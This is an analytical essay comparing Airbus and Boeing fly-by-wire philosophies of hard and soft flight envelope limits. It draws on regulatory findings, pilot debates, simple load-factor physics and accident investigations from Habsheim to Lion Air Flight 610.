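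Direct law takes effect mainly after two or three failures in the inertial reference system, which senses the aircraft's attitude and motion. The stick then moves the control surfaces directly, without any protections. If all electrical power fails, the pilots still have the rudder pedals and a wheel that adjusts the tailplane. Billings wrote that Airbus meant these controls only to keep the aircraft under control while the crew restored the automatic systems.

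Because of this sequence, a stick movement that is safe in one law can be dangerous in another. Holding the stick fully back in normal law gives nearly the maximum lift the wing can produce, but in alternate law it can stall the aircraft. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after failed airspeed readings had put it in alternate law (Brennan and Li, 2017, *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*). The FAA had required the A320 to alert its crew to any such change in the limits. The alert is very important, but pilots also have to know what the new law means for their next action, as they do with autopilot modes.

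Airbus has been trying to make these changes less abrupt. Since 2020 it has given its fly-by-wire aircraft additional alerts and protections that still work in alternate law. It has also been upgrading the A320 and A330 so that the autopilot can stay on after some sensor failures that would once have disconnected it.

### The 777 and 787

Boeing wanted its fly-by-wire aircraft to feel like the ones its pilots already knew. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains that the 777 kept the conventional column, wheel and pedals, although these now send electrical signals. Before building the aircraft, Boeing tested the new control laws on a modified 757 in the summer of 1992. The first officer's controls used the new laws, while the captain's kept their normal mechanical connection.

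The 777's computers still interpret the pilot's inputs. Pulling the column commands mainly a pitch rate at low speed and mainly a load factor at high speed. Unlike the A320's normal law, the 777's law also responds to changes in speed. The pilot trims the aircraft by using a switch to select a reference speed. If the aircraft slows below that speed, the computers lower the nose. The pilot has to pull the column to keep the nose up, and can therefore feel that the aircraft is slow. Flightradar24's *Inside Boeing and Airbus* describes the same arrangement on the 787.

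The Boeing 777's controls become harder to move at the edge of its flight envelope. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, a motor pushes the wheel back, and the pilot can continue only by pushing harder than the motor. At low speed, the computers prevent the trim reference speed from going below a set minimum, so the pilot cannot trim away the effort of flying more slowly, and the column becomes much heavier. The pilot meets similar resistance above the maximum operating speed. Bartley reserves the word "protection" for this kind of deterrent and calls hard limits "limiting". He writes that none of the 777's features "limit the action of the pilot."

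Aviation Today (1999) illustrated the difference with a pilot about to hit a mountain, who could pull 5 g in a 777 but only 2.5 g in an Airbus. The 777's computers would allow 5 g, but the wing could produce it only above about 2.2 times the stalling speed. The structure also only has to withstand 3.75 g, which is the 2.5 g design load plus the usual 50 per cent safety margin.

The 777 also has simpler control modes for failures. Its secondary mode, which follows failures such as the loss of all airspeed and altitude data, removes the envelope protection. In direct mode, signals from the pilot's controls bypass the primary flight computers. Pilots who suspect a fault in those computers can select direct mode with a disconnect switch on the overhead panel. The A320 has no single switch for this, but its pilots can remove the limits by shutting down enough of the flight control computers.

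### The MD-11's mixture

Billings reported that the MD-11, which entered service in 1990, protected against an excessive angle of attack but let the pilot override this protection by applying more force to the controls. The pilot could also override the limits of the automatic thrust system. But an automatic system steadied the aircraft in pitch at all times, even when the pilot was flying by hand, so the MD-11 does not fit on a simple scale from pilot authority to computer authority.

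Douglas made the opposite choice for the MD-11's subsystems, which computers reconfigured automatically after a failure. The crew could clear the resulting alert by calling up a diagram of the affected system, but did not have to immediately. In some phases of flight, the automation was also designed to infer the pilots' intentions, and it adjusted the aircraft and engines to match the recommended procedure. Pilots could run any subsystem manually, but they then lost its automatic protection.

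This division of authority between pilot and computer can be defended. A pilot can judge whether avoiding a hill justifies straining the wing. The right response to a failed pump is usually the same every time, so a designer can work it out in advance. But automating that response assumes that the designer has anticipated the failure and that the sensors have identified it correctly.

### Full back stick near the stall

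Suppose a pilot in level flight closes the throttles and tries to hold altitude by pulling the stick or column back, eventually all the way.

As an A320 slows in normal law, the computers keep adjusting the elevator and tailplane to hold the flight path, and the centred stick gives the pilot no hint that the speed is falling. At the threshold of the angle of attack protection, the automatic trimming stops, and the pilot has to hold the stick back to go any slower. The alpha floor function then commands full thrust. If the pilot keeps the stick fully back, the aircraft settles at its maximum permitted angle of attack, lowering its nose if necessary. The stick is still commanding the greatest angle available, and the computers block only the last few degrees that would stall the wing, so Flightradar24's description of them as "ignoring your commands" is slightly misleading.

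In a 777, the column takes steadily more force to pull back as the speed falls below the reference speed. In most modes, the automatic throttle turns on and adds thrust. Then the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column, warns that a stall is near. A pilot who keeps pulling hard enough will stall the aircraft. To get the most lift from the wing, the pilot has to hold the column near the point where the shaker starts, which takes some skill.

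The crew of Asiana Flight 214 reached this stage at San Francisco. According to the NTSB, the instructor called out the speed and applied full thrust at 90 feet, when the speed had fallen to 110 knots. The column went fully back and the stick shaker activated, but too late to prevent the crash. The automatic throttle was in HOLD mode and had not activated. The NTSB later wanted Boeing's training manual to explain and demonstrate when the automatic throttle does not protect against low speed.

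Hard limits would not necessarily have saved that aircraft, because a control law cannot give an aircraft height or speed it lacks. For example, on 26 June 1988, soon after the A320 entered service, an Air France crew flew one low and slowly past spectators at Habsheim airfield in eastern France, with the engines near idle. It struck trees beyond the runway, and three of the 136 people aboard died. The pilots had descended below 100 feet, where alpha floor does not operate, so the computers did not add thrust. The angle of attack limit still worked, and the aircraft did not stall. But it could not climb over the trees until the engines had sped up, and the crew had called for thrust too late. Billings cited the flight as a case of pilots operating below the cutoff for some of the A320's protections.

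The fatal A320 crash also affected the aircraft's approval in the United States. An organisation that had observed the French investigation asked the FAA to require the flight recorder to store more information, and the FAA agreed to almost all of its requests. The recorder had to store the positions of both the sticks and the control surfaces, because investigators could no longer work out one from the other.

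### What the manufacturers say they believe

Airbus and Boeing describe their principles in similar terms, and Billings could have accepted the following statements from both. The first of ten design requirements in a presentation by Airbus (2017) is that the pilot "is ultimately responsible for the safe operation of the aircraft." Another is that crews can, if required, "exercise their full authority by performing intuitive actions." Under Boeing's stated philosophy, as Brennan and Li summarise it, the crew is also responsible for safety, and automation is there to aid pilots, not to replace them.

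Airbus and Boeing differ over what full pilot authority means. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes Airbus as saying that automation should let the operator "use the safe flight envelope to its full extent." On this view, a pilot who can pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling has more usable authority than one who must approach the limit carefully. For Boeing, authority includes the power to fly outside the envelope. Billings sided with Boeing on this point, warning that hard limits put designers, instead of pilots, "in the position of ultimate command."

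These differences have led people to exaggerate both how far an Airbus flies itself and how much control a Boeing gives its pilot. The A320's computers let the pilot choose any flight path within the limits, and in ordinary airline flying pilots almost never come near a 67-degree bank. Boeing aircraft also move some controls without a command from the pilot. When the thrust of the 777's two engines differs by more than about 10 per cent of their rated thrust, its computers apply rudder to counter the turn, at any speed above 80 knots. A similar system would have helped the crew of China Airlines Flight 006. On the 737 MAX, where only the spoilers are fly-by-wire, Boeing installed software that could move the tailplane against the pilot's wishes.

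Hard limits are not unique to Airbus. The FAA describes a stall-prevention system on the Dassault Falcon 6X, a French business jet, that the crew cannot override. In other conditions for envelope protection, the FAA also noted that such functions can restrict an aircraft's manoeuvrability and introduce unfamiliar behaviour.

Pilots tend to prefer the approach used in the aircraft they fly. Tenney, Rogers and Pew surveyed pilots of Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas aircraft for NASA in *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (1995). According to Brennan and Li, only the Airbus pilots favoured hard limits. They also cite a later survey by Mitchell that found the same tendency, though some of its respondents wanted Airbus to add a switch giving the pilot full authority. Familiarity probably explains much of this, so the surveys are poor evidence about which design is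 safer.

Brennan and Li analysed 188 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, half from Airbus crews and half from Boeing crews. Of the 106 events that began with an automation problem, 61 involved Airbus aircraft and 45 involved Boeing. Of the 46 that began with a mechanical problem, 30 involved Boeing. They found no sign that either manufacturer's philosophy had harmed crews' performance, but the study was not designed to detect such harm. They chose equal numbers of reports from a voluntary system, so the totals do not give accident or incident rates. They also selected reports about automation in general, so perhaps few of the events took an aircraft near its limits.

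### What the pilots can feel

Airbus and Boeing also differ in the feedback they give pilots through the controls. In a 777, a mechanical link joins the two pilots' columns and wheels, so each pilot sees and feels what the other is doing. Motors move the columns and wheels when the autopilot is flying. The A320's sidesticks do not move with each other or with the autopilot. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the computers combine the inputs, and lights warn of the conflict. Either pilot can lock out the other's stick.

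Before the FAA approved the A320, three commenters raised the lack of a connection between the two pilots' sidesticks. One worried that a pilot might not know what the other was doing, and another wanted either pilot to be able to take over safely at critical moments, such as just before touchdown. The FAA agreed that research had shown some connection to be highly desirable, but concluded that its absence was "not, in itself, an unsafe design." It required Airbus to show that either pilot could safely correct or override the other. It also required a suitable indication if the control surfaces came dangerously close to their limits without a command from the crew, unless existing displays were good enough. A320 pilots would depend on that indication because they have no control wheel that turns, like the one the China Airlines captain overlooked.

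The thrust levers were just as contentious. Boeing's levers move as the automatic throttle changes the thrust, but the A320's do not. One commenter wanted the FAA to require moving levers below 1,500 feet. The FAA decided that displays could replace moving levers if they gave at least as much information and crews could monitor the thrust "without the need for exceptional diligence." Fourteen months later, the A320 at Bangalore descended with its engines at idle and its thrust levers stationary.

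Billings left both questions open in 1991. He knew of no problems caused by the unlinked sticks, though he thought they raised doubts about how useful such feedback was. He suspected there was no "one best way" for the thrust levers, and he observed that the concern did not seem to come from the airlines that flew the A320. But he warned that the rare cases in which feedback was inadequate might be discovered only through an accident.

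Accidents since then offer some evidence for each side. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 made conflicting inputs on their separate sticks as the aircraft fell, and linked controls would have made the conflict much harder to miss. Conditions for another sidestick aircraft raised a similar concern, that it may be uncertain which pilot has control (Federal Register, 2007). But the Asiana 777 had thrust levers designed to move, and they stayed at idle in plain view while three pilots missed the falling speed. Moving levers can show that thrust has changed, but they help less when the problem is that it hasn't. Surveys such as Field and Harris (1998), on linked and self-moving controls, can measure how useful pilots find this feedback, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

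Newer sidesticks resolve part of the dispute because they let designers set hard limits without hiding one pilot's actions from the other. Gulfstream's recent business jets have active sidesticks, in which motors move each stick to match the other and can also stiffen it near a limit. The G700 and G800 also have a system that limits the angle of attack, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions*.

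## Should a pilot be able to exceed the limits?

Billings thought pilots should be able to exceed the limits when the safety of the flight required it, unless designers had compelling reasons to prevent it. In his 1991 guidelines, he suggested soft limits to preserve the pilot's authority while making flight safer.

As evidence, Billings cited a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in which the crew of an advanced wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. He also cited several cases in which pilots had exceeded the legal load limits. In nearly all of these, the crew recovered the aircraft, though with damage. He wrote that hard limits would have made such manoeuvres impossible.

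This is wrong about the banked turn if the limits are those of the A320, whose pilots can bank to 67 degrees. A level turn at 50 degrees needs only about 1.6 g. The incident is a good reason to set hard limits wide, but it doesn't show that they should be soft. A pilot might have trouble making the turn at excessive speed. Above the maximum operating speed, the bank limit on the newer A350 tightens to 45 degrees, according to the FAA's special conditions (2014).

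The overloaded aircraft are better evidence, because a 2.5 g limit would have stopped their pilots from pulling out of the dives as hard as they did. But Billings did not say how many cases there were or show that a gentler pull would have ended in a crash. A frightened pilot in a dive may pull harder than necessary. Protections might also have kept some of the aircraft from diving.

Billings conceded that such emergencies were too rare to provide much evidence for either approach. He drew instead on a magazine editorial about fighters, which contrasted the hard limits of the American F-16 with the softer ones of the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27. The chief test pilot of Mikoyan, the MiG's maker, said that the softer approach took more effort but let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative. Billings thought airline pilots occasionally needed to manoeuvre as violently as fighter pilots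 dodging missiles.

Elsewhere in the same memorandum, he gives the A320's envelope limits as an example of error tolerance, a quality he wanted designers to maximise. The two positions are hard to combine because a computer cannot easily distinguish an error from an emergency. The pilot may pull hard on the controls in either case. A soft limit sensibly treats extra force as a sign that the pilot intends to exceed it, but a startled pilot can also pull very hard.

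### Rogers and Lauber

In 1999 two men who had reviewed Billings's draft took opposite sides. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot, chaired the airworthiness committee of the Air Line Pilots Association. John Lauber, who was at the NTSB in 1991, headed Airbus's safety office in Washington.

Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, thought envelope protection highly desirable and did not claim that pilots should be free to break their aircraft at will. But he argued that a designer who blocks a command must have foreseen every situation in which a pilot might need to give it, because otherwise the designer's error replaces the pilot's.

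Rogers cited the F-16, whose designers had not predicted a type of deep stall that pilots later encountered. The control system did not allow the pilots enough control to recover, and they had to eject. The F-16 later received a manual override. Rogers also cited an A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. There was too little weight on its wheels for the computers to detect the landing, so they locked out reverse thrust, and the aircraft could not stop in time. Neither case involved a load limit, but both support his point about foresight.

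Rogers thought a pilot about to hit the ground should be able to exceed the load limit and use the structure's safety margin, which extends to about 3.8 g. He argued that overstressing an aircraft may damage it, but less than hitting terrain would. He estimated by simple scaling that an A320 at a typical descent weight might withstand 4.9 g, though he acknowledged that no engineering analysis supported this figure. He also described a simulated Boeing 727 upset in which the recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g. The aircraft lost more than 5,000 feet and recovered with less than 5,000 feet to spare. With a 2.5 g limit, it would have lost considerably more altitude.

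Lauber's reply appears in Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*. He said the Airbus design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations that required more than 2.5 g. Airline pilots can spend a career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, and few come close to 2.5 g in training. With hard limits, a pilot facing terrain can immediately pull the stick fully back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. Lauber compared this to anti-skid brakes, which take some control away from the pilot but stop the aircraft better. Rogers answered that pilots can turn the anti-skid system off.

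They agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Rogers himself wrote that pilots of conventional airliners, which usually have no instrument showing load factor, may recover too late or too gently because they fear overstressing the aircraft. They disagreed about whether a pilot who has already pulled to the limit should be able to go further.

### What a higher load limit is worth

Some simple physics shows when the extra authority would help. In a wings-level pull-up, the lift beyond what is needed to carry the aircraft's weight bends its path upwards. Near level flight, the path is roughly part of a circle with radius

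R = V² / (g(n − 1))

where V is the speed, n is the load factor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The stall also caps n at (V/Vs)², where Vs is the stalling speed at 1 g. For an illustrative airliner with a Vs of 150 knots, the results are as follows:

| Speed | Most the wing can produce | Radius with a 2.5 g limit | Radius with a 3.8 g limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 1.8 g | 1,390 m | 1,390 m |
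| 237 knots | 2.5 g | 1,010 m | 1,010 m |
| 250 knots | 2.8 g | 1,120 m | 950 m |
| 300 knots | 4.0 g | 1,620 m | 870 m |

Raising the load limit makes no difference below about 237 knots, and the pilot can use all the extra authority only above about 292 knots. Rogers noted that crews may have to escape from terrain at speeds ranging from approach speed to the 280 to 300 knots of a descent, so his argument applies at the fast end of that range.

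Suppose this aircraft is descending at an angle of 5 degrees and a speed of 300 knots when the pilot pulls up into a 15-degree climb. The change of direction takes about 3.7 seconds at 2.5 g and 2.0 seconds at 3.8 g. Once in the climb, an aircraft that pulled 3.8 g is about 47 metres (150 feet) higher over any given point on the ground than one that pulled 2.5 g, which could easily be the difference between clearing a ridge and hitting it.

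But if the pilot waits one more second before pulling, the aircraft will be about 55 metres lower over the same point. A pilot who pulls to 2.5 g immediately therefore ends up slightly higher than one who pulls to 3.8 g a second later. This supports Lauber's argument, provided that hard limits do make pilots act sooner.

The higher limit helps more in a steep dive. Levelling off from a 30-degree dive at 300 knots would use about 217 metres of height at 2.5 g and 116 metres at 3.8 g. These figures are only a guide, because they assume that the load factor builds up instantly and the speed stays constant, but they show why Rogers's case is stronger for recovering from an upset than for avoiding terrain in an ordinary descent.

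At low speed, a limit on thrust can matter more than a limit on load. Rogers's report includes trials in a United Airlines A320 simulator with two engine ratings, roughly 10 per cent apart. In one simulated windshear (a sudden change in the wind), the higher rating reduced the average height loss from 495 feet to 395, and in another from 185 feet to 120. Airlines sometimes choose a lower rating to save fuel and make engines last longer, and the crew may be unable to override that choice. Boeing 777 pilots, too, could not select a higher rating, even in an emergency. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 let pilots push the throttles through a bar to get extra thrust.

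### Terrain escape in an A330 and a 777

Rogers's committee also compared the two designs by flying an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. Airbus's procedure for escaping terrain was to apply full thrust and pull the stick fully back. Boeing's was to apply full thrust, raise the nose to 20 degrees and then hold it no higher than the point where the stick shaker started. The A330 retracted its speed brakes automatically during the manoeuvre, but a 777 pilot had to remember to retract them.

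The committee found no distinct advantage for either aircraft in their responses to preset control inputs. When pilots adjusted their inputs to reach a target, they reached it sooner and performed more consistently in the A330. The 777's soft limits allowed higher pitch rates and loads, so the aircraft spent less time below its starting height, but it did not necessarily lose less height.

In both aircraft, a brisk pull worked better than the gentle pull of 3 degrees per second that crews used in conventional airliners. But none of the US airlines flying Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had adopted the full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Their pilots were therefore subject to the hard limits without getting the main benefit Airbus claimed for those limits.

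The test pilots still preferred soft limits. They called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of a situation the designers had not foreseen. The union deserves credit for publishing results so favourable to the design it opposed. The tests probably understate any advantage of hard limits, though, because pilots on a planned test flight know they are about to pull up. The tests could not measure how long a surprised airline crew would hesitate in each aircraft.

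### An override button

Rogers proposed combining the two designs by giving the aircraft hard limits, so that a pilot could pull fully back without worry, and a button to override them. In one version, each press would raise the load limit by half a g, first to 3 g and then to 3.5 g. In another, the button would remove the protections altogether.

Lauber objected that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall." That is a good objection to removing all the protections, but a button that raised only the load limit would leave the angle of attack limit in place to prevent the stall. His other objection was that airlines would have to train pilots to use the button and had no data to base the training on. This is harder to answer. The pilot would have to recognise in a second or two that 2.5 g was not enough, and in the example above, pulling up a second late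 loses more height than the extra load gains.

Airbus may also have had a practical reason for its choice. Rogers cited unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, suggesting that increasing resistance does not work well as a soft limit on a control that moves only a short distance. If so, Airbus had largely committed itself to hard limits when it chose a small sidestick. Active sidesticks might now make softer limits practical.

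The case for an override also depends on which limit it would remove. A pilot gains nothing by stalling the wing, so if the sensors are working, a hard limit that prevents a stall has the compelling reason Billings asked for. The case for a hard load limit is weaker, because a fast-moving wing can still produce more lift past 2.5 g and the structure should survive somewhat more load. The limit protects against a pilot who pulls too hard in a panic, but it gives up a margin that another pilot might need.

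### How regulators reasoned about load limits

The FAA addressed this question when it approved the A350. It described the extra manoeuvring capacity of conventional airliners as a by-product of their design. Designers make the elevator powerful enough for the most demanding condition, so it has more power than it needs in other conditions. The rules had never set handling requirements for flight beyond the structure's design limits, but some pilots had become used to having the extra capacity for extreme emergencies, such as recovering from an upset or avoiding a collision.

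The FAA concluded that it had "no regulatory or safety reason to inhibit" load limiting. It also adopted part of Airbus's argument, saying that pilots might feel freer to use full stick if they knew the system would protect the structure. Nobody commented on the proposal.

Billings put the burden of proof on designers to justify taking authority away from pilots, whereas the FAA asked whether it had any reason to stop designers from doing so. In its answer, the FAA explained why hard load limits are legal, but it did not estimate how often pilots had needed more than 2.5 g or report what had happened to them.

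The agency did guarantee pilots a minimum load factor. The figures for pulling up are the same as for the A320, except that the A350's 2.5 g may fall gradually to 2.25 g above the maximum operating speed. But other features of the control system may keep the aircraft below those figures in a wings-level pull-up. Airbus only had to show that pilots could readily reach them in turns and that the nose rose satisfactorily with the wings level. This allowance is significant because a terrain escape is a wings-level pull-up.

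Later conditions focus on the effects of the protections. For the A321neo XLR, the FAA required that they not "unduly limit" manoeuvring, interfere with emergency manoeuvres or hinder recovery if the aircraft leaves its envelope. Only the Air Line Pilots Association responded to the proposal, which it supported. The conditions neither require nor rule out the override that Rogers had wanted.

Safety bodies have also avoided choosing between the designs. In a plan dated February 2003, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint effort by US government and industry, asked manufacturers to build protection against low speed and excessive bank into all new aircraft. The plan also included compensation for uneven thrust (CAST, 2003). The summary in SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) specifies "hard or soft limits."

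### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds near New York. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. In the last 150 feet of the descent, the aircraft was slow enough to activate its angle of attack protection.

The NTSB found that this protection let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without risking a stall. It also found that features of the protection kept the aircraft from reaching the highest angle of attack that normal law can allow at that weight and configuration. Even so, the board concluded that the aircraft had delivered the maximum performance available at the time.

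Airbus had designed the limit for a situation much like this one. The captain had no thrust, little height and many other things to think about, and the limit meant he did not have to find the edge of a stall by feel. Rogers might have replied that the computers withheld a few degrees the captain had asked for, but few pilots could have safely used them by hand just above the water. The load limit did not matter at that speed.

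One ditching cannot show that a 777 would have done worse in the same position. A skilled pilot can hold a soft-limit aircraft near its stall warning, and this captain was very experienced. The finding is good evidence that a hard limit on angle of attack can work as intended in a real emergency, but it is little evidence of how often pilots need one.

### Accident rates by generation

Accident statistics cover many more flights. Airbus divides jet airliners into generations. The third introduced glass cockpits and flight management systems, and the fourth added fly-by-wire with envelope protection. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal accidents caused by loss of control in flight is 91 per cent lower for the fourth generation than for the third. The rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroy the aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair is 89 per cent lower.

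By the end of 2025, fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights. None of these aircraft had suffered a fatal loss-of-control accident in the previous ten years. The 91 per cent figure must therefore cover a longer period, because the last ten years alone would give a reduction of 100 per cent.

This is strong evidence that fourth-generation airliners are less likely to crash in this way, and envelope protection is a plausible reason. It is not evidence for hard limits in particular, because the fourth generation includes aircraft with soft limits. Airbus itself names two of these, the Boeing 777 and 787, as examples of aircraft with envelope protection in its account of how protection reduced accidents.

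The figures also don't isolate the effect of envelope protection. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer and differ from older ones in many other systems, and different airlines may fly them on different routes. They have also had no fatal controlled flights into terrain in the last ten years, an improvement probably due in large part to better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Those warnings also matter to the dispute, because a crew warned of a mountain a minute in advance is unlikely to need 3.8 g to avoid it.

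Loss-of-control figures also depend on how the term is defined. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) excludes from the category accidents due mainly to the failure or malfunction of an aircraft system, including those related to the system's design. A crash caused by a faulty protection system might therefore not appear in those figures. The analysis also leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed after takeoff in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The aircraft had lost thrust, so the crash may not count as loss of control anyway.

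Separating the hard-limit aircraft from the soft-limit ones would help, but probably not enough, because one design could be several times safer than the other without a difference appearing in the accident record. Suppose that over ten years the hard-limit aircraft made 150 million flights and the soft-limit aircraft 30 million, with no fatal loss of control in either group. When no such accident has occurred in N flights, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3/N. The true rate could therefore be as high as one accident in 50 million flights for the hard-limit aircraft and one in 10 million for the soft-limit aircraft.

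Results for a single year are even less informative. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airlines' trade association recorded no loss-of-control accidents that year. A better test would compare how often pilots of each aircraft type reach a limit and what happens next. Airlines could look for such events in their flight recorder data, which would give researchers far more cases than the accident record does.

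## What happens when the protection itself is wrong?

A limit on angle of attack can save an aircraft only if the flight control computers receive the correct angle. Billings expected digital devices to fail unpredictably and wanted crews to always be able to manage the consequences. In 1991 he had little experience with fly-by-wire airliners to draw on, but investigators have since examined several such failures in detail.

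### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth in clear, smooth air, with 315 people aboard. Three identical units supplied its flight control computers with data on speed, altitude, angle of attack and attitude, and one of them began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over, but two minutes later the nose dropped without any command from him.

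The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the dive to two separate faults. According to its report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the faulty unit had probably labeled one quantity's value as another, so an altitude, for example, could reach the computers as an angle of attack. These intermittent errors produced brief spikes in the data.

The computers had a filter for such errors. They compared the angles from all three units but normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live average. This dealt with a single spike, but if a second spike arrived just as the stored value expired, the computers accepted it.

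Suppose the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and one sensor's reading spikes to 50. The average of the two values is 26 degrees, far beyond the stall angle, so the computers push the nose down. The middle value of the three sensors would still be 2 degrees.

The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled the stick back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, after losing a total of 690 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost 400 feet, and again the stick had no effect at first.

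The crew could do little to prevent the second dive because the cockpit gave them poor information about the first. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although the aircraft was close to neither condition. Each of the three units had an air data half and an inertial half, each with its own off button. The false angles came from the air data half, but the fault message and warning light pointed to the inertial half. The pilots followed the instructions on their screen, including one to restart a flight control computer. Maintenance staff in Sydney, whom they called by satellite, noticed that many of the messages involved the faulty unit, but their only suggestion, switching off a flight control computer, did not stop the warnings.

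Three seconds after the second dive began, the flight controls dropped into alternate law, which on the A330 has no hard limit on angle of attack. They stayed in alternate law until landing. The crew had not selected it and thought the aircraft was in direct law. Losing the protection probably made the rest of the flight safer, because false angle-of-attack readings could no longer trigger it.

This case supports Billings's premise. Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the gap in the filter. The maker of the data unit had not foreseen its failure either. The ATSB never established what triggered that failure. Investigators thought a software bug or electromagnetic interference unlikely, and lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

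The same investigation identified no other such failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related four-engined A340. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and certification standards allow a hazardous failure up to about once in 10 million flight hours. One event in 28 million hours is within that limit, but it does not rule out a true rate of one in 6 million, which would exceed the limit. The ATSB thought the flaw was very unlikely to have caused a worse outcome, and Airbus rewrote the filter.

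### Air France Flight 447

The protections on another A330 failed differently eight months later. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that ice crystals had collected inside the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, faster than the heaters could clear them. When the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, they disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, as Airbus had designed them to do.

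The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up to more than 10 degrees, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, listed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the events that led to the crash, according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

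According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the captain's display showed a wrong speed for a total of only 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the copilot's display for up to 61. The aircraft took more than four minutes to reach the sea, so the pilots had working speed displays for much of the fall, but the hard limits did not come back. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds, and he then mentioned alternate law. As at Bangalore, a pilot correctly named the state of the automation, but the crew did not act on what it meant.

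AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle of attack data and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, whereas raising the nose silenced it. The cockpit had no angle of attack display, which could have resolved the contradiction.

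The crash is better evidence for Billings's worries about involvement and information than for the case against hard limits. The automation handed over a difficult task at a bad moment to pilots who had hardly ever practised it. Airbus's later effort to keep more protection working in alternate law addresses this weakness. Hard limits may also have contributed, since pilots who cannot normally stall an aircraft may forget that they sometimes can, and full back stick was safe in the law these pilots nearly always flew in. But nearly all the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested also came close to stalling with false airspeeds, and their aircraft had no hard limits.

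### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. When the nose is high, the engine casings produce extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity. The control column then gets lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, which certification rules do not allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). AirlineRatings describes it as an extension of the existing speed trim system, intended to make the MAX handle like its predecessors at a high angle of attack.

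In its original form, MCAS could activate only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, the software moved the tailplane to push the nose down. At low speed, it could move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees over about 10 seconds, roughly half the tailplane's nose-down travel. An earlier design had allowed only 0.6 degrees.

The pilot could interrupt this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again if the measured angle was still too high. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS would repeat this as long as the flaps stayed up. Two uncorrected activations could move the tailplane close to its limit.

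Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back cuts off any automatic trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing had to bypass this feature for MCAS, which was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. The only way to stop MCAS for good was to use two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected all electric trim. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the tailplane.

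The MAX has two angle of attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. A single bad sensor was therefore enough to set it off.

### Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

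According to *Lion Air Flight 610*, an unsigned account, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force near the end of the flight. US certification rules set 75 pounds as the most a pilot should have to apply with both hands, even briefly. Pulling the column moves only the elevator, which could not raise the nose with the tailplane so far out of position.

The Indonesian investigators found fault with Boeing, the airline, its maintenance and the crew. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) names a malfunctioning sensor and poor pilot training among the factors. The findings most important for Billings's principles, summarized in Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash*, were that MCAS relied on one sensor and that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS.

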